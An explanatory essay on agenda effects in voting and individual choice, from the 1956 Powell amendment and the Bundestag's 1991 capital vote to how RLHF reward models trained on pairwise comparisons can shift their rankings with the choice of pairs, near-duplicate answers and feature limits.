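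Their tests did not always agree. For a 1983 spending bill with an amendment on abortion, the two lines were about 90 degrees apart. If some members had voted strategically on the amendment, they would expect the model to fit the final vote better than the amendment vote, but it did not. For a forestry bill, the model did fit the final vote better, but the lines were parallel. After these tests they classed one amendment as a likely killer, seven bills as possible cases and 12 as unlikely, having already ruled out six. A closer look at the history left five cases in all.

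Five out of 134 is less than 4 percent, but this isn't an estimate of how often cycles occur. Finocchiaro and Jenkins point out that leaders may keep a bill off the floor because they fear such an amendment. If members see the danger and vote the amendment down, the bill passes and never enters the list. The search also misses cycles that run the other way, in which the House rejects an amendment and then defeats the original bill, even though the amended bill would have beaten the status quo.

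### The Powell amendment

The one likely case, already famous, was a 1956 House bill to give the states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions against segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, and then defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194.

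William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, explained the defeat by dividing the House into three groups, which Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) describes. In Riker's account, they ranked the options as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
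| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

No group had a majority on its own, so the three groups formed the same cycle as the three voters. Republicans and northern Democrats passed the amendment, and Republicans and southern Democrats then defeated the bill. The northern Democrats got their last choice, which they could have avoided by voting against the amendment, even though they supported it.

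The case became important because Riker used it to argue that majority decisions are often arbitrary or manipulated. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie objects to this view's influence on American political science and re-examines Riker's historical examples, including this one.

The main dispute is about whether enough southern Democrats would have supported the original bill. Riker had to assume that they would, because the House never voted on that bill against no bill at all. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers questioned this assumption in 1990, and Mackie developed their account. If too few southern Democrats wanted the bill, the status quo would have beaten both versions. The status quo would then have been a Condorcet winner, and the amendment would not have changed the outcome.

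Later evidence supports Riker on this point. Party leaders in the House take whip counts, private polls of whether each member intends to vote yes or no or is undecided. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues found a count taken for an expected vote on the school bill without the amendment. It listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to pass easily. Members may change their minds or mislead their leaders, but this is the most direct evidence available of how that vote would have gone had it been held.

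Evans and colleagues concluded that there was a cycle, but the count alone can't establish this. The surviving records described by Grantome, a database of research grants, include Republican whip counts only from 1975 onwards. In 1956 some Republicans may have preferred the original bill to the amended one and voted for the amendment only to defeat the bill. They would have cast the same votes as Republicans who sincerely supported the amendment. If there were enough of them, a majority preferred the original bill to each alternative. The original bill was then a Condorcet winner, and the amendment killed it through strategic voting rather than a cycle.

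Riker later argued that the northern Democrats didn't vote strategically themselves because their constituents would not have understood a vote against desegregation, even one meant to save the school bill. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, replies that the same issues came to a vote in 1957, when the same legislators did vote strategically against the desegregation amendment. The 1957 vote is strong evidence that constituents did not make such a vote impossible, but weaker evidence about what members expected in 1956, since they may have learned from the first defeat. It also suggests that by 1957 they believed the amendment could kill the bill, as Riker said it had.

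*Can Populism Be Defended?* finds Mackie's book less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory. That question is separate from whether Riker misread this vote. Cycles are possible even if he did, and one real cycle would not show that majority decisions are usually arbitrary.

### Bonn or Berlin

On 20 June 1991 the German Bundestag decided where parliament and government should sit after reunification. The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991) lists several proposals, including a motion for Bonn and one for Berlin. Members voted first on a compromise that would have moved parliament to Berlin and left the government in Bonn. They rejected it, with 489 votes against and 18 abstentions, according to the monthly *Blätter*. They also rejected a motion to keep parliament and government in the same place before choosing between the two cities.

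Berlin won by 338 votes to 320. *Abstimmung über den Parlaments- und Regierungssitz, 20. Juni 1991* (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, 2011) shows that the largest parties were deeply split, with 54 percent of the Christian Democrats and 47 percent of the Social Democrats voting for Berlin. The regional difference was greater. Berlin received the votes of 81 percent of members from the new eastern states but only 42 percent of those from the west.

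The final vote shows that Berlin beat Bonn head to head. It is less clear whether Berlin would have beaten the compromise, because the first vote set the compromise against both cities at once. With about 660 members present, at most 153 can have voted for it. Suppose that nobody ranked the compromise last, and that at least ten of the members who voted for it later chose Berlin over Bonn. Then those ten and all 320 Bonn supporters would have preferred the compromise to Berlin, a majority of 330 out of 658, and all 338 Berlin supporters would have preferred it to Bonn. The compromise would have been a Condorcet winner even though it lost the first vote heavily.

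The recorded votes are equally consistent with the opposite conclusion, that the agenda did not affect the result. Many members may have ranked the compromise last because they thought a government could not work well hundreds of kilometres from its parliament. In that case, Berlin could have beaten both alternatives.

Wolfgang Leininger and Franz Urban Pappi each tried to reconstruct the members' rankings from their votes on the motions, and then simulated what other voting procedures would have chosen. Kleiner and Moldovanu (2021), in *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, note that both analyses assume sincere voting. That is a strong assumption here, because a member who wanted Berlin but preferred the compromise to Bonn had to guess which city would win the final vote. If the chances were even, the member would do better to reject the compromise only if it was worth less to them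 than the average of Bonn and Berlin. A vote against the compromise might therefore reflect confidence that Berlin would win as much as dislike of the compromise.

Kleiner and Moldovanu identify conditions under which this problem disappears. They represent the options as a tree, a network without loops, whose links join ideologically close options. They assume that voters' preferences are single-peaked along every path through the tree. A left-right line is the simplest tree, and branches allow for options that don't fit on one line. Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that such preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, although there may be cycles among the other options.

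An agenda is "convex" if every vote divides the remaining options into two connected groups. Kleiner and Moldovanu prove that under a convex agenda, sincere voting is an equilibrium whatever the voters believe about one another, and that it elects the Condorcet winner. Researchers can therefore treat the votes as sincere without knowing what the voters expected. If the compromise lay between Berlin and Bonn, the Bundestag's agenda was not convex, because the first vote grouped Berlin and Bonn together against the compromise. A first vote between Berlin and the other two options would have made the agenda convex.

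In practice, researchers also have to infer the tree from the votes. Kleiner and Moldovanu look for trees that make the agenda convex and fit as many members' voting records as possible. The Bundestag considered eight bills on abortion in 1992, and eight options can form 262,144 different trees. Convexity rules out many of these, but a good fit is still partly due to picking the tree that fits best. The method gave a plausible account of the abortion votes. For the British parliament's votes on Brexit, Kleiner and Moldovanu think explanations without a convex agenda are also promising, if they take into account what the proposals meant politically.

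## Choice models and experiments on people choosing alone

An agenda can also change what a person chooses when deciding alone. Hauser, in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986), gives the example of picking a restaurant. A tourist in an unfamiliar city may settle on Chinese food and then look for a Chinese restaurant, which Hauser calls a top-down agenda. A resident who knows every restaurant may pick the best of each cuisine and then choose among those, which he calls a bottom-up agenda. The tourist may never consider the Italian restaurant they would have liked best.

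To calculate the effect of an agenda, we need a model of how people choose without one. Luce's model, which gives each option a fixed strength, fails when some options resemble each other, as with the red and blue buses. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model that accounts for similarity.

### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's model treats each option as a collection of weighted features, or aspects. The chooser picks one aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This continues until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, because they can't eliminate anything.

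Suppose a traveller can go by plane, train or bus. The plane's own features have a weight of 4, the train's 2 and the bus's 1. The train and the bus also share the aspect of travelling on the ground, with a weight of 3. The weights add up to 10, so the traveller picks the plane's features, and therefore the plane, with probability 4/10. The train can win in two ways. The traveller may pick its own features straight away, or pick ground travel and then prefer the train to the bus:

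P(train) = 2/10 + (3/10 × 2/3) = 0.4

The bus has the remaining 0.2. Without the train, the plane and the bus would each have a probability of 0.5, since each would have a total weight of 4. Adding the train therefore lowers the probability of the bus, which resembles it, more than that of the plane. In Luce's model, both probabilities would fall by the same proportion.

These three options form what Tversky and Shmuel Sattath called a preference tree in 1979. The tree first divides into air and ground, and ground then divides into train and bus. No aspect appears on two separate branches. Trees make the model much easier to use because ten options need at most 18 weights instead of as many as 1,022.

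A traveller could also work down the tree, choosing first between ground and air by their total weights of 6 and 4, and then between train and bus. The probability of taking the train is then 6/10 × 2/3, which is again 0.4. Tversky and Sattath proved that the two procedures always give the same probabilities on a preference tree. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, extend this result to nested logit, a statistical model for choices among options that fall into groups.

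An agenda that cuts across the tree does change the probabilities. Suppose one website sells plane and bus tickets, another sells train tickets, and the traveller has to choose a website first. Tversky and Sattath assumed that the chance of choosing a group is the sum of its members' chances in a free choice. The traveller therefore picks the first website 60 percent of the time, and is then equally likely to choose the plane or the bus. The chance of choosing the plane falls from 40 to 30 percent, and the chance of choosing the bus rises from 20 to 30 percent.

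| Procedure | Plane | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Air or ground, then train or bus | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Plane and bus or train, then plane or bus | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Train–bus, then winner–plane | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Plane–bus, then winner–train | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| Plane–train, then winner–bus | 22% | 37% | 41% |

The last three rows are bottom-up agendas, which for three options are the same as sequential elimination. They have larger effects here than the top-down agendas, and each option does best when it is not in the first comparison.

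### Which models an agenda affects

Hauser proved that Luce's model is the only choice model that no top-down agenda can affect. An experimenter who finds that a top-down agenda changes people's choices can therefore rule out Luce's model. Bottom-up agendas can affect it, as the earlier example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 showed, and Hauser knew of no choice model that was immune to them.

A second theorem identifies the two cases in which a top-down agenda never affects elimination by aspects, whatever the weights. In the first, the options form a preference tree, and a more detailed tree could contain both its divisions and the agenda's. In the second, the options include every combination of certain features, and the agenda divides them by one feature at a time. Hauser's example is a shop that sells colour and black-and-white televisions, each as a portable or a console (a set in a large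 cabinet). It makes no difference if customers are asked to decide first between colour and black-and-white, or first between console and portable. But it does matter if the first choice puts the colour console and the black-and-white portable in one group and the other two sets in another.

Let the weights be 3 for colour, 1 for black and white, 81 for console and 15 for portable. Elimination by aspects then gives these results:

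| Procedure | Colour console | Black-and-white console | Colour portable | Black-and-white portable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 63% | 21% | 12% | 4% |
| Top-down, with the best and worst sets in one group | 56% | 27% | 6% | 11% |
| Bottom-up, console against portable first | 64% | 29% | 4% | 3% |

The least popular television is nearly three times as likely to be chosen when it is grouped with the most popular one. Hauser proved that this grouping always helps the worst option and hurts the best, as long as the best is better than the worst on both features. In a free choice, a shopper who picks "black and white" will probably then eliminate the portable, because the black-and-white console is still available. The agenda removes that console before the last step.

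The colour portable loses half its share when the agenda groups it with the more popular black-and-white console, which is a counterexample to marketers' former belief that a minor product always gains from a comparison with a more popular one. The size of these changes depends on how shoppers judge a group. If they add up the weights of all the aspects in it, the two groups are equally attractive, because each contains all four aspects. The black-and-white portable then gets 8 percent and the colour portable 9 percent, as Hauser reports.

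Bottom-up agendas can help the better products. In the last row of the table, each console is first compared with the portable of the same colour type. This comparison is the easier one because the ratio between the console and portable weights is larger than that between the colour and black-and-white weights. Hauser proved that starting with the easier comparison always favours the two options that are better on the feature being compared, while starting with the harder one favours the other two. With these weights, the second effect is less than half a percentage point for any option.

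An agenda can even lead someone to choose an option that is worse than another in one respect and better in none. In another of Hauser's examples, a tour company offers two trips to Japan on different airlines, one with free drinks on the flight. A rival offers the same trip without the drinks. Nobody would choose the rival for that trip alone. But if the rival adds a trip to Hong Kong, a customer who must pick a company months before picking a destination may prefer the rival for the variety, and then decide on Japan after all. With Hauser's weights, the chance of ending up on the trip without drinks rises from zero to 93 percent. Such a customer may be reasonable, since the agenda can make it worth giving up free drinks to keep a choice of destination open.

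Hauser also hypothesized that when nobody imposes an agenda, people tend to work bottom-up if they know the options well or can easily learn about them, and top-down if the options are unfamiliar or uncertain and searching is difficult. For example, Hauser suggested that a department may choose a subfield first when hiring a junior academic, but compare the best people from different subfields when hiring a professor, because a professor's record is easier to judge.

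Hauser did not test these hypotheses or the predicted effects of agendas. Earlier experiments had supported the underlying models. Tversky tested elimination by aspects on choices among dot patterns, gambles and test scores, and Tversky and Sattath tested trees on choices among celebrities, political parties and shades of grey. But we cannot infer from a good fit in free choice how people choose between groups when an agenda forces them to, and the predictions depend heavily on that.

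### Tasting the same wine several times

In *Order in Choice* (2009), Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had 142 people in Ontario taste two to five samples of wine, one after another, and then name their favourite. The tasters expected different wines made from one grape variety, but each person's samples were all the same wine, so any consistent preference must have come from a sample's position in the order.

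The first sample did better than the second and third in every condition where the comparison was possible. With two samples, about 70 percent of people chose the first. With four or five, the last sample also did well, but only among the half of participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about wine.

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects by supposing that people carry out a sequential elimination in their heads. They compare each new wine with their favourite so far, and the favourite survives with a probability of 70 percent. This gives the following chances:

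| Samples | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The first wine starts with an advantage but must win every later comparison to be chosen, whereas the last wine has to win only one. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that people who knew less about wine did not favor later wines because they were less persistent in making these comparisons.

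In this simple version, the last of five samples is chosen more often than the first. The model fits the data almost perfectly if later favourites are harder to beat, with the third wine having a 75 percent chance of surviving and the fourth 80 percent. But Mantonakis and colleagues added that assumption after seeing the results. The groups were also small. For example, only 21 of the more knowledgeable participants tasted five samples. The experiment is much stronger evidence that position matters than that this process explains why. The effect would presumably be smaller with wines that are easy to tell apart.

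### Choosing from many options in stages

An advantage for the current favourite also affects how well people choose from large sets. In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, Besedes, Deck and colleagues (2015) ran controlled experiments on ways of dividing up a choice with too many options to handle well at once. In one procedure, people chose the best option from each of several small groups and then chose among the winners. In another, they compared each new group with the best option they had found so far.

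The first procedure, which resembles a tournament, improved people's decisions, but the second did not. Besedes and colleagues attribute the second result to status quo bias, a tendency to stay with the option one already has. Someone who followed a fixed ranking without mistakes would do equally well with either procedure, so the difference must come from how people make the comparisons.

Suppose there are 16 options, and people look at four at a time. In the tournament, every option has to win two choices to be selected, one in its own group and one in the final. If people carry their favourite forward and compare it with three new options each time, an option in the first group has to win five choices, while an option in the last group has to win only one. Without status quo bias, random error would favour the late options. A strong enough bias reverses this and lets a mediocre early choice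 survive.

Tibor Besedes recommends the tournament, with groups of four, for everyday decisions such as choosing a phone or a retirement plan. But people may not adopt it on their own. An earlier version of the research, *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload* (2012), reports that people tended to prefer the procedures they performed worse with.

### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

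Position and status quo bias can produce agenda effects in people with consistent preferences. Some people may also have preferences that form a cycle, which makes the money pump possible. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089. Each accessory seems worth its small extra cost, until the price reaches $2,593. The buyer then realises that the accessories together aren't worth $504 and would prefer the basic car.

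Tversky designed five gambles to produce a cycle in the same way:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Participants saw the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers. Someone who overlooks small differences between slices will take the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. But the difference between the slices for a and e is obvious, so the same person may choose e over a.

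Tversky tested 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair 20 times. For six of them, the majority choices contained a cycle. The first participant, for example, chose a over b in 75 percent of trials, b over c in 85 percent, c over d in 80 percent and d over e in 85 percent, but chose e over a in 85 percent. If every comparison went the usual way, a sequential elimination in the order e, d, c, b, a would end with this person choosing a, while the order d, c, b, a, e would end with them choosing e.

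Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur, not how common they were. Selecting participants was sensible for that purpose, since the later sessions tested each person afresh, but it means we can learn little about people in general from the figure of six out of eight. In a separate group of 36 unselected students, 13 met the selection criterion, which was only that they usually chose the larger prize in three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. Random error can easily produce that pattern over a few trials.

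Researchers have also disagreed about what the main data show. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) describes several reanalyses. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne concluded that the results did not require rejecting transitivity if each participant could have a different ranking. In 2006, Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos used a newer statistical method and concluded that the majority choices contained cycles.

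Even someone who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a most of the time may have a consistent ranking at any one time. Suppose their ranking shifts at random between a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, the rankings of the original three voters, with each equally likely. They will then make each of those three choices two-thirds of the time. Any single ranking agrees with one or two of the three choices, so if choices vary only because the ranking shifts, the three probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. Regenwetter and colleagues found that Tversky's data met this condition.

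The order of comparisons in an agenda can affect the result if the ranking shifts between comparisons, but not if it stays the same until the choice is complete. In the first case, repeating each comparison many times would only make the cycle clearer.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez ran larger experiments to separate cyclic preferences from error. They asked people to make every choice twice and assumed that each person had a fixed true preference but sometimes made a mistake. If the error rate for a choice is e, a person gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 32 percent of people change their answer, the estimated error rate is 20 percent. Someone with cyclic preferences should usually show the same cycle both times, which random errors would rarely produce. The table gives the estimated share of people with cyclic preferences among gambles a, c and e.

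| Participants | How they saw the probabilities | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| 417 students | Numbers | 5% |
| 327 students, with prizes 100 times as large | Numbers | 1% |
| 161 students | Pie charts with numbers | 1.8% |
| 160 students | Pie charts only | 5.8% |
| 139 people recruited online | Pie charts with numbers | 1.1% |
| 201 people recruited online | Pie charts only | 5.8% |

The estimate for the first group fell to 3 percent when Birnbaum and Gutierrez allowed less consistent people to have higher error rates. By contrast, 80 of the 340 people recruited online, or 24 percent, met Tversky's criterion.

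These estimates could miss some cycles, because a person who ignores a difference of 1/24 but notices one of 2/24 would choose consistently among a, c and e but have a cycle among all five gambles. However, when Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked at all the pairs in the first two groups, only 5 of 417 people and 10 of 327 took the larger prize in every neighbouring pair but chose e over a.

The higher rate with pie charts alone suggests that a few people saw similar slices as equal, as Tversky had intended. Birnbaum and Gutierrez could not fully reproduce the earlier results, and they suspect that Tversky's separate cards made the slices harder to compare than charts lined up on a screen. Other researchers, including one team that used computers, had also found that about a third of their participants met Tversky's criterion.

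Inconsistent choices were much more common than cyclic preferences. When participants saw the same pair again, those in the first group reversed 18.5 percent of their choices and those in the second reversed 16 percent.

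## Reward models trained on pairwise preferences

When developers train a reward model, an answer that loses a comparison stays in the data and still gets a score, rather than being eliminated. The agenda is the set of answers developers include, the pairs they ask people to compare, and how often they ask about each pair. Each of these can change which answer scores highest, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

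*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the full procedure that includes training the reward model, differs from an election. Voters usually judge a fixed list of candidates, whereas labelers see only a small sample from an unlimited supply of answers, and nothing guarantees which labelers will judge which answers. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged.

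### From comparisons to a score

Once people have marked the better answer in many pairs, developers fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the model's prediction is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Training minimises the average of −ln P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.69 to this loss if the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 if the winner leads by one point, and 1.31 if the winner trails by one point. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the text, so similar answers tend to get similar scores.

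Finally, developers train a language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is an answer's score, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). When β is 1, a lead of 0.69 points roughly doubles an answer's probability relative to its rival's. When β is 0.1, the same lead multiplies that relative probability by about 1,000. With a weak penalty, a small difference in scores can therefore largely determine which answer the trained model gives.

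### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which pairs are compared affects only how precise the scores are, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the answers. If people's choices don't follow the model, which pairs are compared can change the ranking, and collecting more labels does not help.

Suppose three equally large groups have the rankings of the original three voters, so that two-thirds of people prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. If developers never compare a with c, the best-fitting reward model scores a above b by ln 2 (about 0.69) and b above c by the same amount. These scores fit the collected data perfectly, but they put a above c by 2 ln 2. The model therefore predicts that 80 percent of people prefer a to c, when only 33 percent do.

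If developers leave out a–b instead, the order is b, c, a. If they leave out b–c, it is c, a, b. The answer that would have lost the missing comparison always comes first.

Developers can have this effect without leaving out a pair completely. The next table shows what happens when they compare a with c more or less often than the other pairs.

| How often developers compare a with c | Order of scores | Predicted share who prefer a to c |
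|---|---|---|
| Never | a, b, c | 80% |
| Half as often as the other pairs | a, b, c | 58% |
| Equally often | Three-way tie | 50% |
| Twice as often | c, b, a | 43% |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand the method can influence the result through their choice of comparisons as well as their labels. In this example, supporters of c could put it first by contributing extra, honestly labelled comparisons of a with c.

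### The link to the Borda count

When developers compare every pair of answers equally often, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, or average win rate. The fitted scores make the data most probable, and at those scores each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

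Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in 2023. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the exact equation for the usual case, in which developers also penalise large scores. Each answer's actual average win rate equals its predicted win rate plus λ times its score, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This still produces the Borda ranking.

The Borda count may not choose the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank blue over red over green and two rank red over green over blue. These are the same rankings as in the earlier Borda example.

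| Colour | Share preferring it to red | To blue | To green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 1.2 |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 0.4 |

A majority of people like blue best, so it beats both other colours, but red gets the highest score. The fit predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 percent do. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so this kind of agenda effect can occur without one. Here too, the winner depends on how often each pair is compared, and blue comes first if developers compare red with green less than a third as often as each of the other pairs.

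Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider the choice of red counterintuitive, but one can defend it as a compromise because everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. However, red's lead depends on how often people compare it with green, and that frequency is not evidence of whether they prefer red to blue.

### What happens when developers add an option

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this example by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on simulated preferences. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons, and the prompt asked the model to name its favourite colour. With only red and blue as options, standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered blue. When the researchers added green, without changing anyone's preference between red and blue, RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red.

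They describe this as a violation of IIA, which they define in Arrow's sense, where what changes is how people rank a third option. But their simulation changes which options are available, so it more directly shows that the procedure violates choice consistency, because red wins only while green is available. Arrow's condition also fails, as the earlier Borda example showed.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that RLHF assumes IIA when it shouldn't. This sounds like the opposite complaint, but they mean Luce's version of IIA, which concerns the odds between two options. Their example resembles the red and blue buses. If half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, adding the word "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should leave "dog" with half the choices. A model that satisfies Luce's condition and gives all three words equal scores predicts only a third.

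The two complaints are compatible. Once training has fixed the scores, they imply the same odds between two answers regardless of which other answers are available. But the scores depend on which other answers were in the training data and how people judged them.

Luce's condition causes the most trouble when people choose from more than two answers at once. Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a shorter answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when each comparison contained one answer from each model, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A large majority preferred GPT-4's answers in both setups.

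To see why, suppose 70 percent of people prefer GPT-4's style and pick at random among its three answers. Each of those answers then wins only about 23 percent of the time, while the single answer from GPT-3.5 wins 30 percent. The reward model treats the four answers as unrelated, so it scores GPT-3.5's answer highest. In this simplified version, the error occurs whenever fewer than 75 percent of people prefer GPT-4's style. Developers can largely avoid it by showing people pairs, for which Xu and colleagues found the problem much less pronounced. But they also found that two alternative training methods fail badly even with pairs.

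### Near-duplicate answers

Showing answers in pairs only partly solves the problem of similar answers. In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of an option doesn't change the result. The Borda count lacks this property, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning lacks a version of it suited to scores. Adding a new answer can change the scores by more than a negligible amount, however similar it is to an existing one.

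In the three-group cycle, a, b and c tie when every pair is compared equally often. Adding a copy of b breaks the tie, even if people treat it exactly like b and choose between the two at random. Answer a beats both b and its copy with two-thirds of the votes, while c loses to both by the same margin, so the scores put a first, b and its copy next, and c last. The copy has the same effect on the scores as comparing a with c half as often as the other pairs.

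Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how different it is from the rest. They represent answers as points in a space and set each answer's weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. For example, if the space is a square and three answers are at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the third, lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the two similar answers share the remaining 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the resulting scores are robust to near-duplicates.

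Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weighted method with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, standard training gave the highest average score to descriptions that mentioned romance. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions that mentioned art scored highest. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with both datasets.

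This example shows that duplicates can change what a reward model favours, but not how often they do. Procaccia and colleagues chose it to illustrate the problem and expect ordinary answers to the same prompt to fall less neatly into categories. The proof also assumes that people compare every pair many times, whereas each description of Paris appeared in only one comparison. The weights are useful only if people make similar judgements of answers that are close together in the space. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" may be close together but very different in value.

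### The features behind the score

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model computes a list of features from the text and typically adds them up with fixed weights to get the score. This limits the rankings it can produce.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two basic requirements for reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that the features allow, the scores produce that ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, violates both requirements.

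Their proof uses answers with two features, and we can follow it with specific numbers:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group values the second feature four times as much as the first, while the smaller group dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. So 60 percent of people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c. The best fit separates neighbouring answers by about 0.27 points. The first feature alone produces these equal steps, so the fit gives the second feature no weight.

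We now add a very close copy of each answer. Each copy has slightly less of the first feature, and the copy of c also has slightly more of the second, with the increase half the size of the decrease. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the larger group because it has more of the second feature and the smaller group because it has less of the first. But the reward model gives weight only to the first feature, so it ranks the copy below c. Comparing c with its copy hardly changes the weights because the two answers are so similar. If the copies are close enough, the reward model gets this pair wrong even though everyone agrees about it.

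Ge and colleagues note that an earlier proof, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues in 2020, relied on comparing some pairs more often than others. Their own proof holds even when every pair is compared equally often, so developers can't avoid the problem by balancing the data. If developers replace people's individual labels with the majority's choice for each pair, the scores satisfy pairwise majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues designed a method that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top. Among the answers that the features allow in each place, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote, and it never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers. They present the method as a theoretical contribution and don't claim it produces better language models.

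Developers can also give the model richer features, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* why this doesn't remove the problem. They prove that a reward model's excess loss, compared with a predictor that knows people's pairwise preferences perfectly, is exactly the sum of two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish answers people judge differently, and the other from preferences among the distinguishable answers that no set of scores can reproduce.

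The three-group cycle shows how one part can replace the other. If the features can't tell a from c, the model must give them the same score, although two-thirds of people prefer c. If the features distinguish all three answers, the model could give each its own score, but no scores can match three two-thirds majorities that form a loop. In both cases, the model does best by predicting 50 percent for every pair, so its total loss is the same.

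Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, preferences among kinds of sushi, and judgments of chatbot answers. As they added features, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. An ideal fit could give extra features zero weight, so adding them could not make it worse, and the increase in total loss beyond that point must come from limited data or from how the scores were fitted. The experiments are still useful evidence that richer features can expose disagreements that a single score can't represent.

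### One label for each pair

Reward learning has worked well despite its many theoretical faults, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because of how developers collect labels. Usually only one person judges each pair, so the data record a win or a loss rather than a split such as 60–40. If developers collect one label for every pair, an answer's average win rate depends only on how many opponents it beats. The fitted reward model therefore ranks answers as the Copeland rule does, and an answer that beats all the others gets the highest score.

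This proof shows that the scores are consistent with the labels, but the labels may not represent what most people prefer. In the colour example, suppose the judge is a person chosen at random, separately for each pair. Red always beats green, so it beats both other colours whenever it beats blue, which happens 40 percent of the time. Blue beats both others 36 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time. Red is therefore slightly more likely than blue to come first, even though blue is the Condorcet winner among the five people.

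A reward model also learns from many prompts. If the same disagreement appears in thousands of them, the network will probably learn people's average preference instead of memorising each label. That average again produces the Borda ranking.

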